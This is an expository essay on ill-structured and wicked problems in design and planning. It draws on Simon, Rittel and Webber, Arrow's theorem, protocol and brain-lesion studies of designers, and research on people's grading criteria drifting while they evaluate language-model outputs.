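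Simon drew a more conservative conclusion from similar observations. He kept GPS and added a memory that could interrupt it. He argued that programs fifteen years old already worked partly in this way. An early chess program he wrote with Newell and J. C. Shaw had separate move generators for purposes such as controlling the centre of the board and protecting the king. When a position had features relevant to one of these purposes, the corresponding generator proposed moves. GPS had a planning method that solved a simplified version of a problem and then tested the plan on the full version, much as a robot tests its plans on the world. These programs lacked a very large store of knowledge that features of the problem could call up. Simon therefore saw no reason to think that ill-structured problems would require new concepts.

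Simon's argument shows that a program made from familiar components could keep revising its own problem. He didn't explain how to fill the memory, or how to make it retrieve concerns about noise, rather than the price of copper, when a waste pipe runs over a dining room. He acknowledged that researchers had little experience with such memories and that unexpected difficulties might emerge. He also left out language understanding and object recognition, although an architect needs both to learn anything from a client or a model.

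Newell's point about vagueness is harder to answer. In Simon's example, the requirements (70 degrees inside, −5 outside) are definite as soon as the architect recalls them. A client who says the hall should feel welcoming gives the architect no such number. Somebody has to turn the remark into a wider door, a window beside it or a warmer light before a solver can test anything, and Simon's diagram has no separate step for this. Simon does warn that a solver tends to fit new information into the categories it already has. An architect who mainly thinks about lighting may hear "welcoming" and choose a lamp, when the client was thinking of somewhere to sit down and take off wet boots.

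### Designing without final goals

In the 1973 paper, most of the missing requirements already exist in the architect's memory, a handbook or a specialist's head before anyone retrieves them. Simon later went further in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, where a chapter on planning for a whole society discusses designing without final goals, in which carrying out a plan changes what people want from it. *Social Planning*, a set of University of Colorado course notes on the chapter, summarizes his argument that new experiences are certain to change the criteria by which people choose, and that each step of a plan creates a new situation from which fresh design can begin.

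Suppose a town closes a street to cars for one summer to prevent accidents. Cafés put tables outside, and older residents start meeting there in the afternoons. By autumn, people judge proposals for the street partly by how much shade and seating they provide. The residents hadn't mentioned benches in the spring because they had no reason to want them in a street full of traffic.

Simon compares this kind of design to painting in oils. Each patch of colour changes the picture and may give the painter an idea they didn't start with. He thought a search could even proceed with little guidance beyond a general preference for what is new or interesting. The course notes make a similar comparison with software, whose specification and code often develop together because people learn what they want from the next version by using an early one.

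This is harder for a goal test to handle than a forgotten requirement. A better memory would have helped the architect with the waste pipe, but even a perfect record of the residents' wishes in spring would not have included the benches. A planner who fixed the test in spring would have kept counting accidents. To keep the test up to date, somebody has to ask people again after each step, because they may no longer accept the aims they started with.

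### Requirements that depend on knowledge of people

This account suggests a difficulty for AI systems without models of humans, though this is an inference. Simon doesn't discuss such systems, and nobody has tested the point on one. Many of the requirements an architect recalls depend on facts about people. Even in the heating problem, the target is 70 degrees because people are comfortable at that temperature, though the outside temperature and the rate of heat loss are facts about the climate and the walls. Other requirements exist because people sleep at night, dislike being overheard and carry shopping in from the car.

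A system without a model of humans could still run Simon's loop. It could divide the house into parts, detect an outside wall and retrieve the method for calculating heat loss. But if it put a bedroom next to the living room, nothing in its memory would indicate that noise could keep a child awake, so the finished plan would pass all the system's tests.

People could supply some of this knowledge in a form that requires no human model. Building codes already set a maximum height for a stair, and a program can apply that limit without modeling how people climb. This works as long as the people who wrote the code foresaw the situation. But a search program may well produce a layout that no code covers, such as one in which the only way to the bathroom is through someone else's bedroom. An architect would immediately object to the lack of privacy, even without a written rule.

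If Simon is right, the client and architect will think of many requirements only when they see a drawing, even if they try to list them all in advance, so they would have to look at drafts and add requirements as they went. If they state each addition as a measurement or a rule about the layout, the system still needs no human model, although people are now doing the noticing and recalling. If they just reject drafts until they like one, they bring back some of the pressure on the audit that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to reduce.

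How much a system without a model of humans misses depends on how many of the requirements concern people. Most of the departments in Murray's account dealt with engines, guns and other equipment, and a system with information only about machinery could retrieve much of what they knew. But Murray also lists accommodation among the subjects the Director of Naval Construction had to understand, because the crew needs a place to sleep.

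## Why the criteria of wicked problems depend on stakeholders

An architect's client or a Board of Admiralty can end an argument about a design by accepting the design. City planners often have nobody who can do this. Horst Rittel came to think that the standard methods of planning ignored this difficulty. He had studied mathematics and physics in Germany and worked there in operations research, which uses mathematical models to find the best available decision. He taught design at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1963 and proposed the term "wicked problem" at a seminar there in 1967.

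*Wicked Problems*, by the systems scientist C. West Churchman (1967), described the seminar in the journal *Management Science*. According to Churchman, Rittel used the term for badly formulated problems of social systems, where the information and consequences are confusing and the many clients and decision makers have conflicting values. Proposed solutions often turn out worse than the symptoms. Churchman added that, judging by the discussion, problems that weren't wicked seemed to occur only in places like nursery school and academia.

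Rittel developed the idea with Melvin Webber, a city planner at Berkeley. They presented an early version of their paper at a scientific meeting in Boston in December 1969 and published the revised version in 1973. They thought earlier planners had succeeded with paved streets, clean water and sewers because most people agreed on wanting them, so efficiency was a good enough measure of success. By the late 1960s, people were asking who gained and who lost from each plan, which efficiency doesn't measure.

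Rittel described a similar disappointment with systems analysis in *On the Planning Crisis*, a lecture he gave in Karlsruhe in autumn 1971. Its methods had made NASA's missions and large defence systems possible, and enthusiasts then proposed using the same methods for urban renewal, health care and even law enforcement. Rittel considered several of the large projects failures. He said that residents in American urban renewal revolted against being "planned at", however pleasant the new buildings were.

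### The ten properties

Rittel listed eleven properties of wicked problems in the lecture. The 1973 paper has ten, because Rittel and Webber combined two closely related properties about formulation. The table groups the ten by what the planner lacks and gives the paper's numbering in brackets.

| What the planner lacks | Properties |
|---|---|
| A fixed formulation | The problem has no definitive formulation (1). It can count as a symptom of another problem (8). People can explain it in many ways, and their choice of explanation determines the remedy (9). |
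| A list of options, or a reusable method | Nobody can list all the possible solutions or all the permissible moves (6). Every wicked problem is essentially unique (7). |
| A true-or-false verdict and a final test | Solutions are good or bad, not true or false (3). They have no immediate test and no ultimate one (4). |
| A stopping rule | The work has no natural end (2). |
| Free trial and error | Every attempt has lasting consequences (5). The planner has no right to be wrong (10). |

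Rittel and Webber use poverty to explain why a planner can't begin with a fixed formulation of the problem. Poverty is partly low income, which may result from a weak regional economy or a lack of skills. A planner who blames a lack of skills has to look at schools and decide which part of schooling is failing, while one who blames poor health will look at clinics. Once planners have said what the problem is, they have also said roughly where to intervene.

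This makes it impossible to collect all the information before working on a wicked problem. Rittel imagines writing a tame problem on a sheet of paper and giving it to a knowledgeable person, who eventually solves it without asking for more information. He then imagines locking someone in a room with the question of whether a company should introduce a new product. The person soon comes out to ask what kind of product it is and which markets the company expects to sell in. Later, after choosing five machines of a certain type, the person needs to know whether the building can carry their weight. Nobody would have written down how much weight the building can carry without already thinking of those machines. To include every such fact, whoever wrote the problem down would have to anticipate every possible solution, and would then have no reason to delegate the problem.

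So far, this could also describe Simon's architect, who looks up the coldest likely temperature only when designing the heating. The role of stakeholders is clearer when people disagree about causes. Rittel and Webber mention that people blame street crime on too few police, too many police, too many guns, inadequate laws or a lack of opportunity. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and they say no rule can identify the correct one. People choose the explanation they find most plausible, and their worldview influences this choice most.

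Evidence can probably help people choose between explanations of a wicked problem, even if it can't settle how to judge a solution. For example, a city could add patrols in some districts but not in others and compare the number of burglaries. If burglaries fell no faster in the districts with added patrols, it would be harder to blame a shortage of police. But residents who agreed on all the numbers might still disagree about whether to judge policing by burglaries alone or also by how often officers stop innocent people.

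Stakeholders might also disagree about how broad the problem is. Street crime may be a symptom of poverty, and a company's inventory delays may be a symptom of how it organizes its purchasing department. Rittel and Webber observe that people in an organization tend to see problems on a level below their own, so a police chief asked what is wrong with the police will probably request better equipment. A broader formulation is harder to act on, but a narrow one may lead planners to treat a symptom and make the underlying problem worse. A firm that computerizes an office procedure may save money at first and then find the procedure more expensive to change.

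The range of options is just as open. A chess player has exactly twenty legal first moves, but nobody has drawn up a list of permissible ways to reduce street crime. Rittel and Webber consider disarming the police, repealing some of the laws that define crimes, and giving free loot to would-be thieves. Most people would reject the last of these at once, but they would be using their own judgement. Repealing laws would reduce the number of recorded crimes, so an optimizer scored on that number might well choose it.

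Methods also transfer poorly from one wicked problem to the next. The same method solves every quadratic equation, but Rittel and Webber warn that a city planning a subway shouldn't just copy San Francisco's, even if the two cities look alike. Differences in where people live or how they commute may matter more than the similarities. The planners can still learn from San Francisco, but they can't be sure beforehand which lessons will apply.

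Planners face two separate difficulties in judging a plan. First, as Rittel says, what is good for A is often not at all good for B, and nobody can show that A's judgement is superior. Second, a plan's consequences continue to appear over time. Suppose a new freeway cuts journey times in its first year, but after ten years new suburbs have filled it with traffic, and after twenty the shops on the old main road have closed. Even people with identical values might praise the freeway in the first year and regret it in the twentieth. If all the consequences appeared on the first day, the commuter and the shopkeeper would still disagree about whether the freeway was good.

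Someone solving a chess problem can stop on finding a forced checkmate in three moves, but a planner has no natural point to stop, because they can always try to improve the plan. Rittel connects this with what he calls the paradoxes of rationality. He defines rational behaviour as trying to anticipate the consequences of an action before taking it. Every consequence has further consequences, so logic alone gives no reason to stop tracing them. Starting is also hard to justify, because tracing consequences takes time and money, and a rational person should first consider the consequences of spending them. The further ahead the person looks, the more uncertain the forecast becomes and the less it helps with the decision. Finally, a model that included everything important would have to include itself, since the choice of model affects which consequences the planner can see.

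People do stop studying wicked problems. They could adopt a rule, such as ending the study when another month would cost more than it would probably save. But somebody still has to estimate the savings and decide whose savings to count, which brings back the original disagreement.

Trial and error is limited for a similar reason. Companies cannot build trial factories, and highway departments cannot build trial freeways. Rittel and Webber contrast planners with scientists, who offer hypotheses for others to refute and expect no blame when someone does. Planners are responsible for what they do because other people have to live with the results. How much this limits trial and error varies from case to case. A town that closes a street to cars for one summer can reopen it in the autumn at little cost to most people, though cafés that bought tables for the street may lose money.

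### What people decide before anyone optimizes

Operations research has a definite procedure for finding the best plan, but people make most of the disputed decisions before the computer starts searching. In Rittel's description, the analyst defines the possible solutions, excludes those that violate some constraint, chooses a measure of effectiveness, and searches for the remaining solution with the highest score. Rittel and Webber extend their objection about the measure to the solutions and the constraints, and consider these first three steps very likely more essential than the search.

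Even constraints that appear to be physical facts can depend on what a stakeholder decides to accept. Rittel gives the example of a company that makes prefabricated building parts and delivers them by truck. The lowest underpass in the delivery area limits the combined height of the truck and its load, but the company could pay to have the underpass raised or lift tall parts over it by helicopter. If it treats the height as fixed, it has decided not to do either. Rittel calls most constraints decisions of resignation. Which ones a planner accepts may depend on the planner's power. For example, the highway authority could rebuild an underpass that a small builder has to accept.

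The measure of effectiveness involves a more serious choice. Suppose a freeway along the river would save each of 20,000 commuters ten minutes a day but demolish 40 homes, while a route over the hill would save each commuter six minutes and demolish five homes. The river route saves an extra 20,000 × 4 = 80,000 minutes a day, or about 1,333 hours, but demolishes 35 more homes. If the two routes are otherwise equal, the river route scores higher only if the formula treats a home as worth less than 1,333 / 35, or about 38, commuter-hours a day. A computer can calculate this threshold, but the planners can't determine from traffic counts whether a home is worth more or less than that.

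An analyst could reasonably reply that this is a good reason to report the threshold and let others choose. The analyst could also rule out some plans. If a third route saved three minutes and required the demolition of 50 homes, the other two would be better for any positive values placed on homes and minutes, and the commuters and the families could agree to drop it. Calculation is therefore useful even when nobody has settled the weights. But this agreement lasts only while everyone accepts the list of criteria, and somebody may point out that the third route is the only one that avoids the hospital.

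Churchman doubted that an honest report would be enough. He accused operations researchers of solving one piece of a wicked problem and leaving the rest to somebody else, presumably a manager. In his words, this tames only the "growl", so the problem "no longer shows its teeth before it bites". He proposed a strict moral principle that anyone who tames part of a wicked problem but not the whole does wrong. He knew this would seem ridiculous to management scientists, whose teachers had told them to work only on feasible problems.

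The analysts' natural defence is to tell the manager plainly what they have left out. Churchman considers this weak, because a large computer program and months of expensive data collection make most of the problem seem under control, whatever the analyst says about the limits of the work. He asks whether a legally sufficient warning is enough, or whether the analyst and manager must reach a deep understanding of what remains unsolved. He doesn't conclude that the analysts are to blame, but leaves the question open and calls it a wicked moral problem for the profession.

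### Whose valuation counts

To find the right price for a home by combining everyone's preferences, the analyst would need what economists call a *social-welfare function*, a rule that uses information about how individuals fare, or what they prefer, to rank outcomes for society as a whole. Rittel and Webber argue that social scientists have found no such function for a society with conflicting values, which in their view has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. They also deny that the public good results automatically when everyone chooses for themselves. Their counterexample is air pollution, since each driver gains from a car trip while everyone breathes the exhaust.

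The economist Kenneth Arrow had already proved that a social-welfare function based only on people's rankings can't satisfy several modest requirements at once. Suppose a finite group of two or more people rank at least three options, and a rule turns every possible set of their rankings into one collective ranking without cycles. If the rule puts A above B whenever everyone does, and ranks A against B using only people's rankings of those two, then it always follows the same person's strict preferences.

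The familiar problem with majority voting shows how this can happen. Imagine three groups of equal size who are voting on a freeway along the river, over the hill or through a tunnel:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | River | Hill | Tunnel |
| Riverside residents | Hill | Tunnel | River |
| Hill residents | Tunnel | River | Hill |

The commuters and the hill residents prefer the river to the hill, so the river wins by two groups to one. The commuters and the riverside residents prefer the hill to the tunnel, so the hill beats the tunnel by the same margin. But both groups of residents prefer the tunnel to the river, so the tunnel beats the river. Whichever of the three the council chooses, two thirds of the voters would prefer one of the others.

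With many other sets of rankings, one route would beat both of its rivals, so Arrow's theorem doesn't show that every vote ends like this. It also doesn't show that fair decisions are impossible, because it covers only rules that use rankings. A rule that measured on a common scale how strongly people feel could add up the scores. But then somebody has to decide how the loss of a family's home compares with a commuter's ten minutes, which is again the question of whether a home is worth more than 38 commuter-hours a day.

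Rittel and Webber's argument is broader than Arrow's, though less exact. Even if a rule had every mathematical property one could ask for, the people who lost under it could still ask why it should apply to them. Arrow's voters also start with a fixed set of options, while people in a planning dispute may disagree about whether to consider a tunnel at all. Later writers dispute how much of this belongs in the definition of a wicked problem, and *Crossing the wicked frontier* mentions one scheme that puts "value-laden" problems in a separate category.

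### How criteria come out of an argument

If no formula can settle the criteria, the people affected have to work them out among themselves. Rittel thought they were well placed to do so, because the knowledge needed for a wicked problem is spread over many people, and those with the best knowledge are usually the ones the solution will affect. He called this a *symmetry of ignorance*, since nobody knows better by virtue of a degree or a title. Planners might be experts in guiding the process, but not in the problem itself.

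Rittel admitted that he was deliberately exaggerating, and the claim is more convincing for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Residents may know better than any engineer which road their children cross on the way to school, but the engineer knows better whether a bridge will stand. The symmetry applies best to what Rittel calls *deontic* premises, statements about what ought to be the case. He argued that every step in a plan depends on such a premise, and that professional training doesn't justify it. An engineer can calculate how much a wider bridge would cost, but has no special authority on whether the town ought to spend that much to shorten the queue.

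A reader also can't recover these premises from the finished plan. Rittel therefore wanted people to explain their judgements while the work was going on, which he called *objectification*. A judgement is objectified when other people understand the reasons for it, even if they still disagree. This differs from scientific objectivity, where a measurement comes out the same whoever makes it. Rittel hoped objectification would help people forget less, doubt more, find the issues that most needed discussion, and keep some control over anyone who planned on their behalf.

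Explaining a judgement means dividing it into smaller ones. Someone who favours a plan may cite its capital cost, maintenance cost and safety, and then divide the capital cost into construction and site costs. But eventually they have to say "that seems about right" without giving further reasons. If they divide each judgement into three, one unexplained judgement becomes three after one round and nine after two. Rittel concluded that people who want to be more systematic must make more of these off-hand judgements, although each one covers less.

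In *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (1970), Werner Kunz and Rittel had proposed a way to keep track of such discussions, called an *issue-based information system* (IBIS). An *issue* is a question that people dispute, a *position* is a possible answer, and an *argument* supports or opposes a position. The system also records questions of fact, and people can link one issue to another that arises from it. Rittel developed IBIS first on paper and later for computers.

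In the Karlsruhe lecture, Rittel's example of planning by argument is a company that is considering a new plant. The company first has to decide whether to build it at all, then which of three sites to use, and then whether the building should have one storey or two. A small issue map of the case might look like this, with invented sites and arguments:

| Issue | Position | Argument for | Argument against |
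|---|---|---|---|
| Should the company build a plant? | Yes | The old plant can't fill its orders | Demand may fall again next year |
| | No | The company could pay another firm to make the goods | The other firm might copy the design |
| Which site should it use? | By the river | Barges can deliver steel | The river floods |
| | By the railway | Goods can leave by train | Night trains would wake people nearby |
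| | Outside town | The land is cheap | Workers without cars can't get there |
| How many storeys should it have? | One | Heavy machines can stand anywhere | The building would fill the whole site |
| | Two | There would be room for a yard | The upper floor would need strengthening |

Suppose the managers began with two criteria for a site, the price of the land and access to transport. A nurse who lives beside the railway objects that night trains would wake her. Anyone comparing the sites now has to consider noise, including the noise of trucks if the plant goes outside town. A manager replies that the trains could run only by day. This raises a new issue, since customers may want their goods by morning. The group has added noise to the criteria in the company's original plan, and can trace that addition to the nurse.

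Simon's architect also acquires criteria during the work, but when the architect remembers that people in the dining room will hear the waste pipe, nobody disputes that the noise is undesirable. In the plant dispute, the managers may accept every fact about the trains and still refuse to give up the railway site. An IBIS can't settle this dispute, because three arguments for a site don't necessarily outweigh one against it, and the table doesn't specify their relative importance.

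Rittel said that deliberation needn't end in agreement. He thought it might produce understanding, which would at least not make agreement less likely. In his description of the plant, the group discusses the positions, somebody decides, and the discussion moves on to the next question, but he doesn't say who decides if the parties still disagree. A company's managers normally have that power, so the nurse may contribute the most important argument and still lose. People who haven't moved to the area yet can't contribute at all. Rittel argued for the method from general principles, and the lecture includes no trial comparing plans made with and without it.

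### Missing information and missing authority

The two accounts differ in what remains to be decided once the solver has all the facts. If Simon's architect had a perfect memory and the client could see every possible drawing, the architect could complete the list of requirements and the client could accept a house that meets them. If the freeway planner had a complete record of what each resident wants and how strongly, and an accurate forecast of each route's effects over the next fifty years, the planner would know who is going to object to each route and why. But the planner would still have to decide how much a home counts against a commuter's time, and would have no more authority to decide that than before.

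Whether a problem is wicked depends on who is entitled to judge the result as well as on what people are trying to build. Simon's solver lacks information, while Rittel and Webber's planner also lacks the authority to settle the criterion for a good solution. An organization can sometimes supply that authority. Rittel said that the older systems approach failed for planning problems outside "a strong autocratic decision structure" like the military's. Murray's battleship fits this, because the Board of Admiralty had the final say. If the navy had needed the consent of every fishing port and taxpayer, designing the same ship might have been a wicked problem.

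Power to impose a criterion doesn't make it acceptable to everyone. A dictator could declare that a home is worth 20 commuter-hours a day, which would give engineers a definite goal test, but the family by the river would have the same reasons to object. An elected council is in a better position because many of the people who lose a vote will accept that the council had the right to hold it. They may obey the decision and still think the road is a mistake. Rittel and Webber are right that the vote doesn't prove the plan correct, but it can give the engineers a legitimate specification, which may be all they need to start.

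Rittel thought that producing ideas was easy and that a computer might help with it, but that a computer could do nothing to reduce the ideas to one, because this takes judgement. This is out of date as a claim about ability, since a language model can now compare three sites and give sensible reasons for preferring one. A system with a good model of the residents might also predict that the nurse will object to night trains, and so supply some of the information that Simon's solver lacks, but this would not give it the authority to decide how much her sleep matters.

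## Do the three kinds differ in kind or in degree?

Simon thought that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague, and that the same mental processes could solve both kinds. The first claim doesn't establish the second. As the design researcher Kees Dorst argues in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes* (2006), two things can differ even if it is hard to draw a line between them. Evening and night differ, for example, although no exact minute separates them.

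Dorst also disputes Simon's claim that the architect's problem soon becomes well structured because memory supplies what is missing. He says that nothing in the example supports this, and that Simon is only restating his assumption that people can solve only well-structured problems. The architect has to interpret the task before recalling anything useful, and each interpretation influences the next, so two architects with the same client may end up solving quite different problems. Simon's architect is imaginary, so the example can't settle the dispute, and recordings of real people at work are better evidence.

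### Recordings of puzzle solvers and designers

In *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces* (1992), Vinod Goel compared people thinking aloud as they solved puzzles with people thinking aloud as they designed things. He knew of no earlier experiment on the distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems.

In one puzzle, the solver must work out which digits the letters stand for in the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, given that D is 5. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 = 10, so T must be 0, with 1 to carry. The next column adds L, L and 1, which always gives an odd number, so R is odd. Each step follows with certainty from the rules, and anyone can check the final answer, 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970.

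The designers were professionals. The architects designed a self-service post office for the Berkeley campus, the mechanical engineers designed a postal machine for it, and the instructional designers planned a beginners' course on a fairly complicated computer system. Each worked from a one-page brief for two to three hours, while the experimenter played the client and answered questions. Goel divided the transcripts into statements averaging eight seconds, and recorded what the person was doing in each and where the information came from. He examined twelve design recordings and four puzzle recordings, but the published results come from only three designers and two students who solved the DONALD puzzle. The students' transcripts came from a book by Newell and Simon.

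| Measure | Design | DONALD puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that came from explicit deduction | 1.3% | 41% |
| Parts into which a solver divided the problem | 34 (an architect) | 6 (one for each column) |
| Possible links between parts that the solver considered | 7.4% of 1,122 | 20% of 30 |

Goel attributes the difference in deduction to the type of constraint. The constraints of a puzzle define it, so someone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess. Most constraints on a design are negotiable. An architect who persuades a client to renovate their old house instead of building a new one is still designing. Laws of nature aren't negotiable, but they allow so many designs that a designer can deduce very little from them. Designers can also choose which connections between parts to consider, but a puzzle solver can't, because any column of the sum may carry a digit into the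 next.

The two groups also searched differently. A puzzle solver who followed a wrong path learned only that it was wrong, and had to start again on another. Designers rarely threw an idea away, but changed it a little at a time, and they often left one part unfinished to work on another. They also tried to change the brief to suit what they already knew how to do, whereas a puzzle solver who tried to change the problem would have seemed to be refusing to take part.

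These are large differences, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The designers were experts and the puzzle solvers were undergraduates, so some of the differences may be due to experience. Goel chose clear cases from each end of the range, so his recordings can't show whether there is a gap in the middle or a gradual change. He also acknowledges that the differences appear only in a more abstract description, and that the two kinds of problem are difficult to tell apart at the level of individual states and operators. Simon's claim was about the basic processes, so a defender of Simon can accept all of Goel's figures. The same chess program also plays very differently in the opening and the endgame.

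### A designer's three hours as a computer program

Goel did this research with Peter Pirolli, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley. Pirolli's *Knowledge and Processes in Design* (1992), the final report on their project, describes features that they expected to find in all design work. Designers divide a problem into what Goel and Pirolli call *leaky modules*. A designer working on the doors of the post office may have to assume something about the mail storage, or put the doors aside and decide on the storage first. For this reason designers make each decision only provisionally. They also work in recognizable phases, first structuring the problem, then sketching preliminary ideas, refining one of them and finally working out the details. Goel couldn't divide the puzzle recordings into similar phases, because each path either led to the solution or didn't.

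The same project also produced some of the better evidence for Simon. Pirolli and a colleague wrote a computer simulation of one instructional designer, who had planned six lessons on a text editor for an office of ten secretaries. The simulation was meant to produce the same written output as the designer, in the same order. It used Soar, a general problem-solving system that Newell had helped to develop. Soar works by search. When it has no direct way to carry out an operator, it sets up a new problem space to find one, much as the General Problem Solver set up subgoals. The program used about 300 rules and finished in 1,050 steps. At roughly ten seconds of human thought per step, that is about 2 hours and 55 minutes, compared with about three hours for the designer.

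A program made from familiar parts could simulate a real designer's steps through an ill-structured task, but Pirolli and his colleague wrote its rules after studying that designer's transcript. The simulation therefore shows that rules and search are enough to describe one finished piece of design, not that the program could have planned a different course or identified a requirement missing from its rules.

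The project also included an experiment on drawing, which a transcript of words tends to miss. Goel asked industrial and graphic designers to use either freehand sketches or precise, draughtsman-like diagrams during part of their work. They produced more alternatives when they could sketch. A sketch is ambiguous, so a designer can draw a light bulb, see it as a human head, and get a new idea. In a puzzle like DONALD, a symbol that could mean two things would only cause mistakes.

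### Brain injuries that affect planning but not puzzles

If the same processes solve all problems, a brain injury that impairs one of them should affect both puzzles and design tasks. Researchers studied this in an architect with damage to his right prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They asked him to redesign their laboratory and gave the same task to another architect of similar age and education. The patient understood the task, called it very simple, and still had the knowledge of an experienced architect. But he didn't begin a preliminary design until two thirds of the session had passed.

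Goel's *Creative brains* (2014) examines the patient's sketches. Designers normally develop a rough idea through many small changes. The patient could produce fragments of ideas, but couldn't turn one into the next. He said he normally made sketches on top of sketches, but now had "three or four contradictory directions" on the same piece of paper. Goel argues that the patient made his drawings too exact too early, so he couldn't step back from their details. This agrees with the sketching experiment, though one patient is too few to support a general conclusion.

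In *Right BA 10 lesions impair performance on real-world planning*, Goel, Gossai and colleagues (2023) tested a much larger group. They compared 56 Vietnam War veterans who had penetrating brain injuries with 14 healthy people. Each person planned two trips, one that drew on familiar knowledge and one that didn't. They also did a tower task, a puzzle in which the solver moves discs between pegs to build a given tower. The 18 veterans with injuries in a region at the very front of the right half of the brain planned the trips worse than the healthy group, but did no worse on the tower task. Like Goel's architect, they treated the trips too concretely.

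Trouble with anything new doesn't explain these patients' results, because unfamiliar trips lowered scores by about the same amount in every group. But planning a trip may be a more sensitive test, which would reveal a mild problem that the tower task misses. To rule this out, researchers would want to find patients with the opposite pattern, who fail at puzzles but plan trips normally.

*Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* reports a pattern of this kind in logical reasoning. Patients with damage on the left did worse when the premises settled the answer. For example, if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, then Ann is taller than Carol. Patients with damage on the right did worse when the premises left the answer open, as when Ann is taller than both Bob and Carol and the question is which of those two is taller.

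This is good evidence that people use partly different brain systems for different tasks, but the division doesn't match Simon's. Both reasoning tasks have a definite goal test, because "it doesn't follow" is the correct answer to the second one. The same article describes an experiment in which people had to rearrange the letters IKFEN into the word "knife", a word for a kitchen utensil, or any word at all. The right prefrontal cortex became more active as the instructions became looser. Yet even the loosest version has only 120 arrangements, all of which a program with a dictionary could check. The number of possibilities a person has to keep open seems to matter more than whether a test exists, and this number can increase gradually.

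Stephen Reed (2015), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, compared Simon's paper with more than forty years of later research. He considered ordinary puzzles, puzzles that need insight, classroom problems and design problems. For each, he examined building a representation of the problem, recognizing it as a familiar type, and searching for a solution. He concluded that Simon was right that the same principles apply to every problem, but that they apply differently as problems become more ill structured.

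Reed's conclusion is compatible with most of what Goel found. People solving either kind of problem represent, recognize and search, but a student may recognize the type of a classroom problem at once and spend the rest of the time calculating, while an architect keeps building new representations until the end. A difference in degree therefore fits the evidence best for these two kinds of problem, although the brain injuries show that a person can lose much of the ability to solve problems at one end of the range and still solve those at the other.

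### Designers who revise the problem along with the solution

A recording can also show whether designers add criteria as they work, as Simon supposed. In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Nigel Cross (2001) studied nine industrial designers with 5 to 20 years of experience. Each had two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. The researchers had prepared information sheets on topics such as materials, the client's views and a passenger survey, and handed one over whenever a designer asked about its topic. Five design teachers then graded the results.

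None of the nine treated the assignment as fixed. After 26 minutes, the third designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He remembered that trains already dispose of waste through their toilets, and was shocked to learn that these were holes that opened onto the track. So he decided to replace that arrangement too, and began to design a container that would suck in the litter and compress it. The judges gave his design the highest mark for creativity. Another designer widened the task from a bin to a whole system for getting litter off the train, then narrowed it again when he was running out of time.

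Dorst and Cross describe this as *co-evolution*. The designer finds some structure in the problem and uses it to form part of a solution, which changes how the designer sees the problem. This continues until the problem and the solution fit each other. Mary Lou Maher and her colleagues had proposed the model a few years earlier for computer programs.

One episode gives some support to both Simon and his critics. Newspapers made up 40 per cent of the litter, cleaners complained about collecting them, and the railway wanted to recycle. All nine designers decided that newspapers should be collected separately on the train, and each thought the idea was original. In an earlier study, 21 students with the same assignment had done the same. This agreement suggests that the new criterion came more from the information they were given than from personal invention, which fits Simon's account. But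 the designers then used the idea very differently. Some added a rack to each bin, and one put a newspaper rack on the end wall of each passenger compartment.

The designers also had to decide whose interests should come first. The brief involved a manufacturer, the railway, the passengers and the cleaners, and some designers began by choosing one of these groups. A designer in a laboratory can put the cleaners first and continue working, but if the train were real, the passengers could object that they hadn't been consulted.

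*Solution driven versus problem driven design* (Corinne Kruger and Cross, 2006) reanalysed the same nine recordings and found that the designers worked in different ways. One designer, who made 39 per cent of his statements while generating solutions and 4 per cent while gathering information, received an overall mark of 3.4 out of 10. Another, who made 16 per cent while generating solutions and 39 per cent while gathering information, received 5.4. Designers who concentrated on solutions tended to get higher marks for creativity and lower marks overall, but at most three designers used each strategy, and one of those who concentrated on solutions received the second-best overall mark.

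Later research supports co-evolution as a description of design beyond this one experiment. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that design teams regularly revised the problem and the solution together, often when the team leader prompted them, and that these revisions were associated with remarks expressing uncertainty. Ball and Christensen (2019), in *Advancing an Understanding of Design Cognition and Design Metacognition*, list co-evolution among the design strategies for which there is good evidence. But a designer who changes a goal hasn't necessarily improved it. The change could be a sensible response to new information or a way of avoiding the hardest part of the job.

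### Graders who change their criteria

Even people who only grade somebody else's work can change their criteria, much as designers change their assignments. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), participants graded texts written by a language model so that the researchers could use the grades to find automatic checks that agreed with human judgement. The participants changed or refined their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*.

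Suppose a shop owner wants short product descriptions and decides to pass any that are accurate and under fifty words. The twentieth description meets both conditions but recommends a rival's product. The owner fails it and adds a rule against mentioning rivals. Two of the first nineteen may also break the new rule, which would make their grades out of date. The owner could hardly have written this rule at the start, because it had never occurred to them that a description might advertise another shop.

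Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade, but need to grade to find out what their criteria are. One participant could refine a criterion only after grading several texts. Another gave a text a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, although they didn't think it was bad. Grades given this way make the person's judgement look more stable than it was, and a program fitted to them would copy the earlier opinion.

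*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports a similar drift among subject experts and ordinary users. It also reports that some themes became less common in people's criteria after they read outputs, possibly because the examples narrowed their attention. For example, people who have just read ten badly formatted answers may demand better formatting and forget to ask whether the answers are correct. Their new criteria would then reflect that batch of answers more than what they want in general.

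Researchers could test this by dividing people at random into groups, giving each group a different batch of outputs, and then asking everyone to grade the same new batch. If the groups' criteria converged as they read more, the drift would look like a discovery of something they already cared about. If the criteria stayed different, people would mostly be reacting to the outputs they had happened to see. Until someone runs this experiment, the safest conclusion is that people's stated criteria change during the work, and not always for the better.

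On either explanation, it is hard to write a goal test in advance. A list of criteria written before the grading will omit some, while a list written afterwards may depend too much on the examples. So even a small task with one judge and no public controversy can meet the definition of an ill-structured problem.

### Is "wicked" a useful category?

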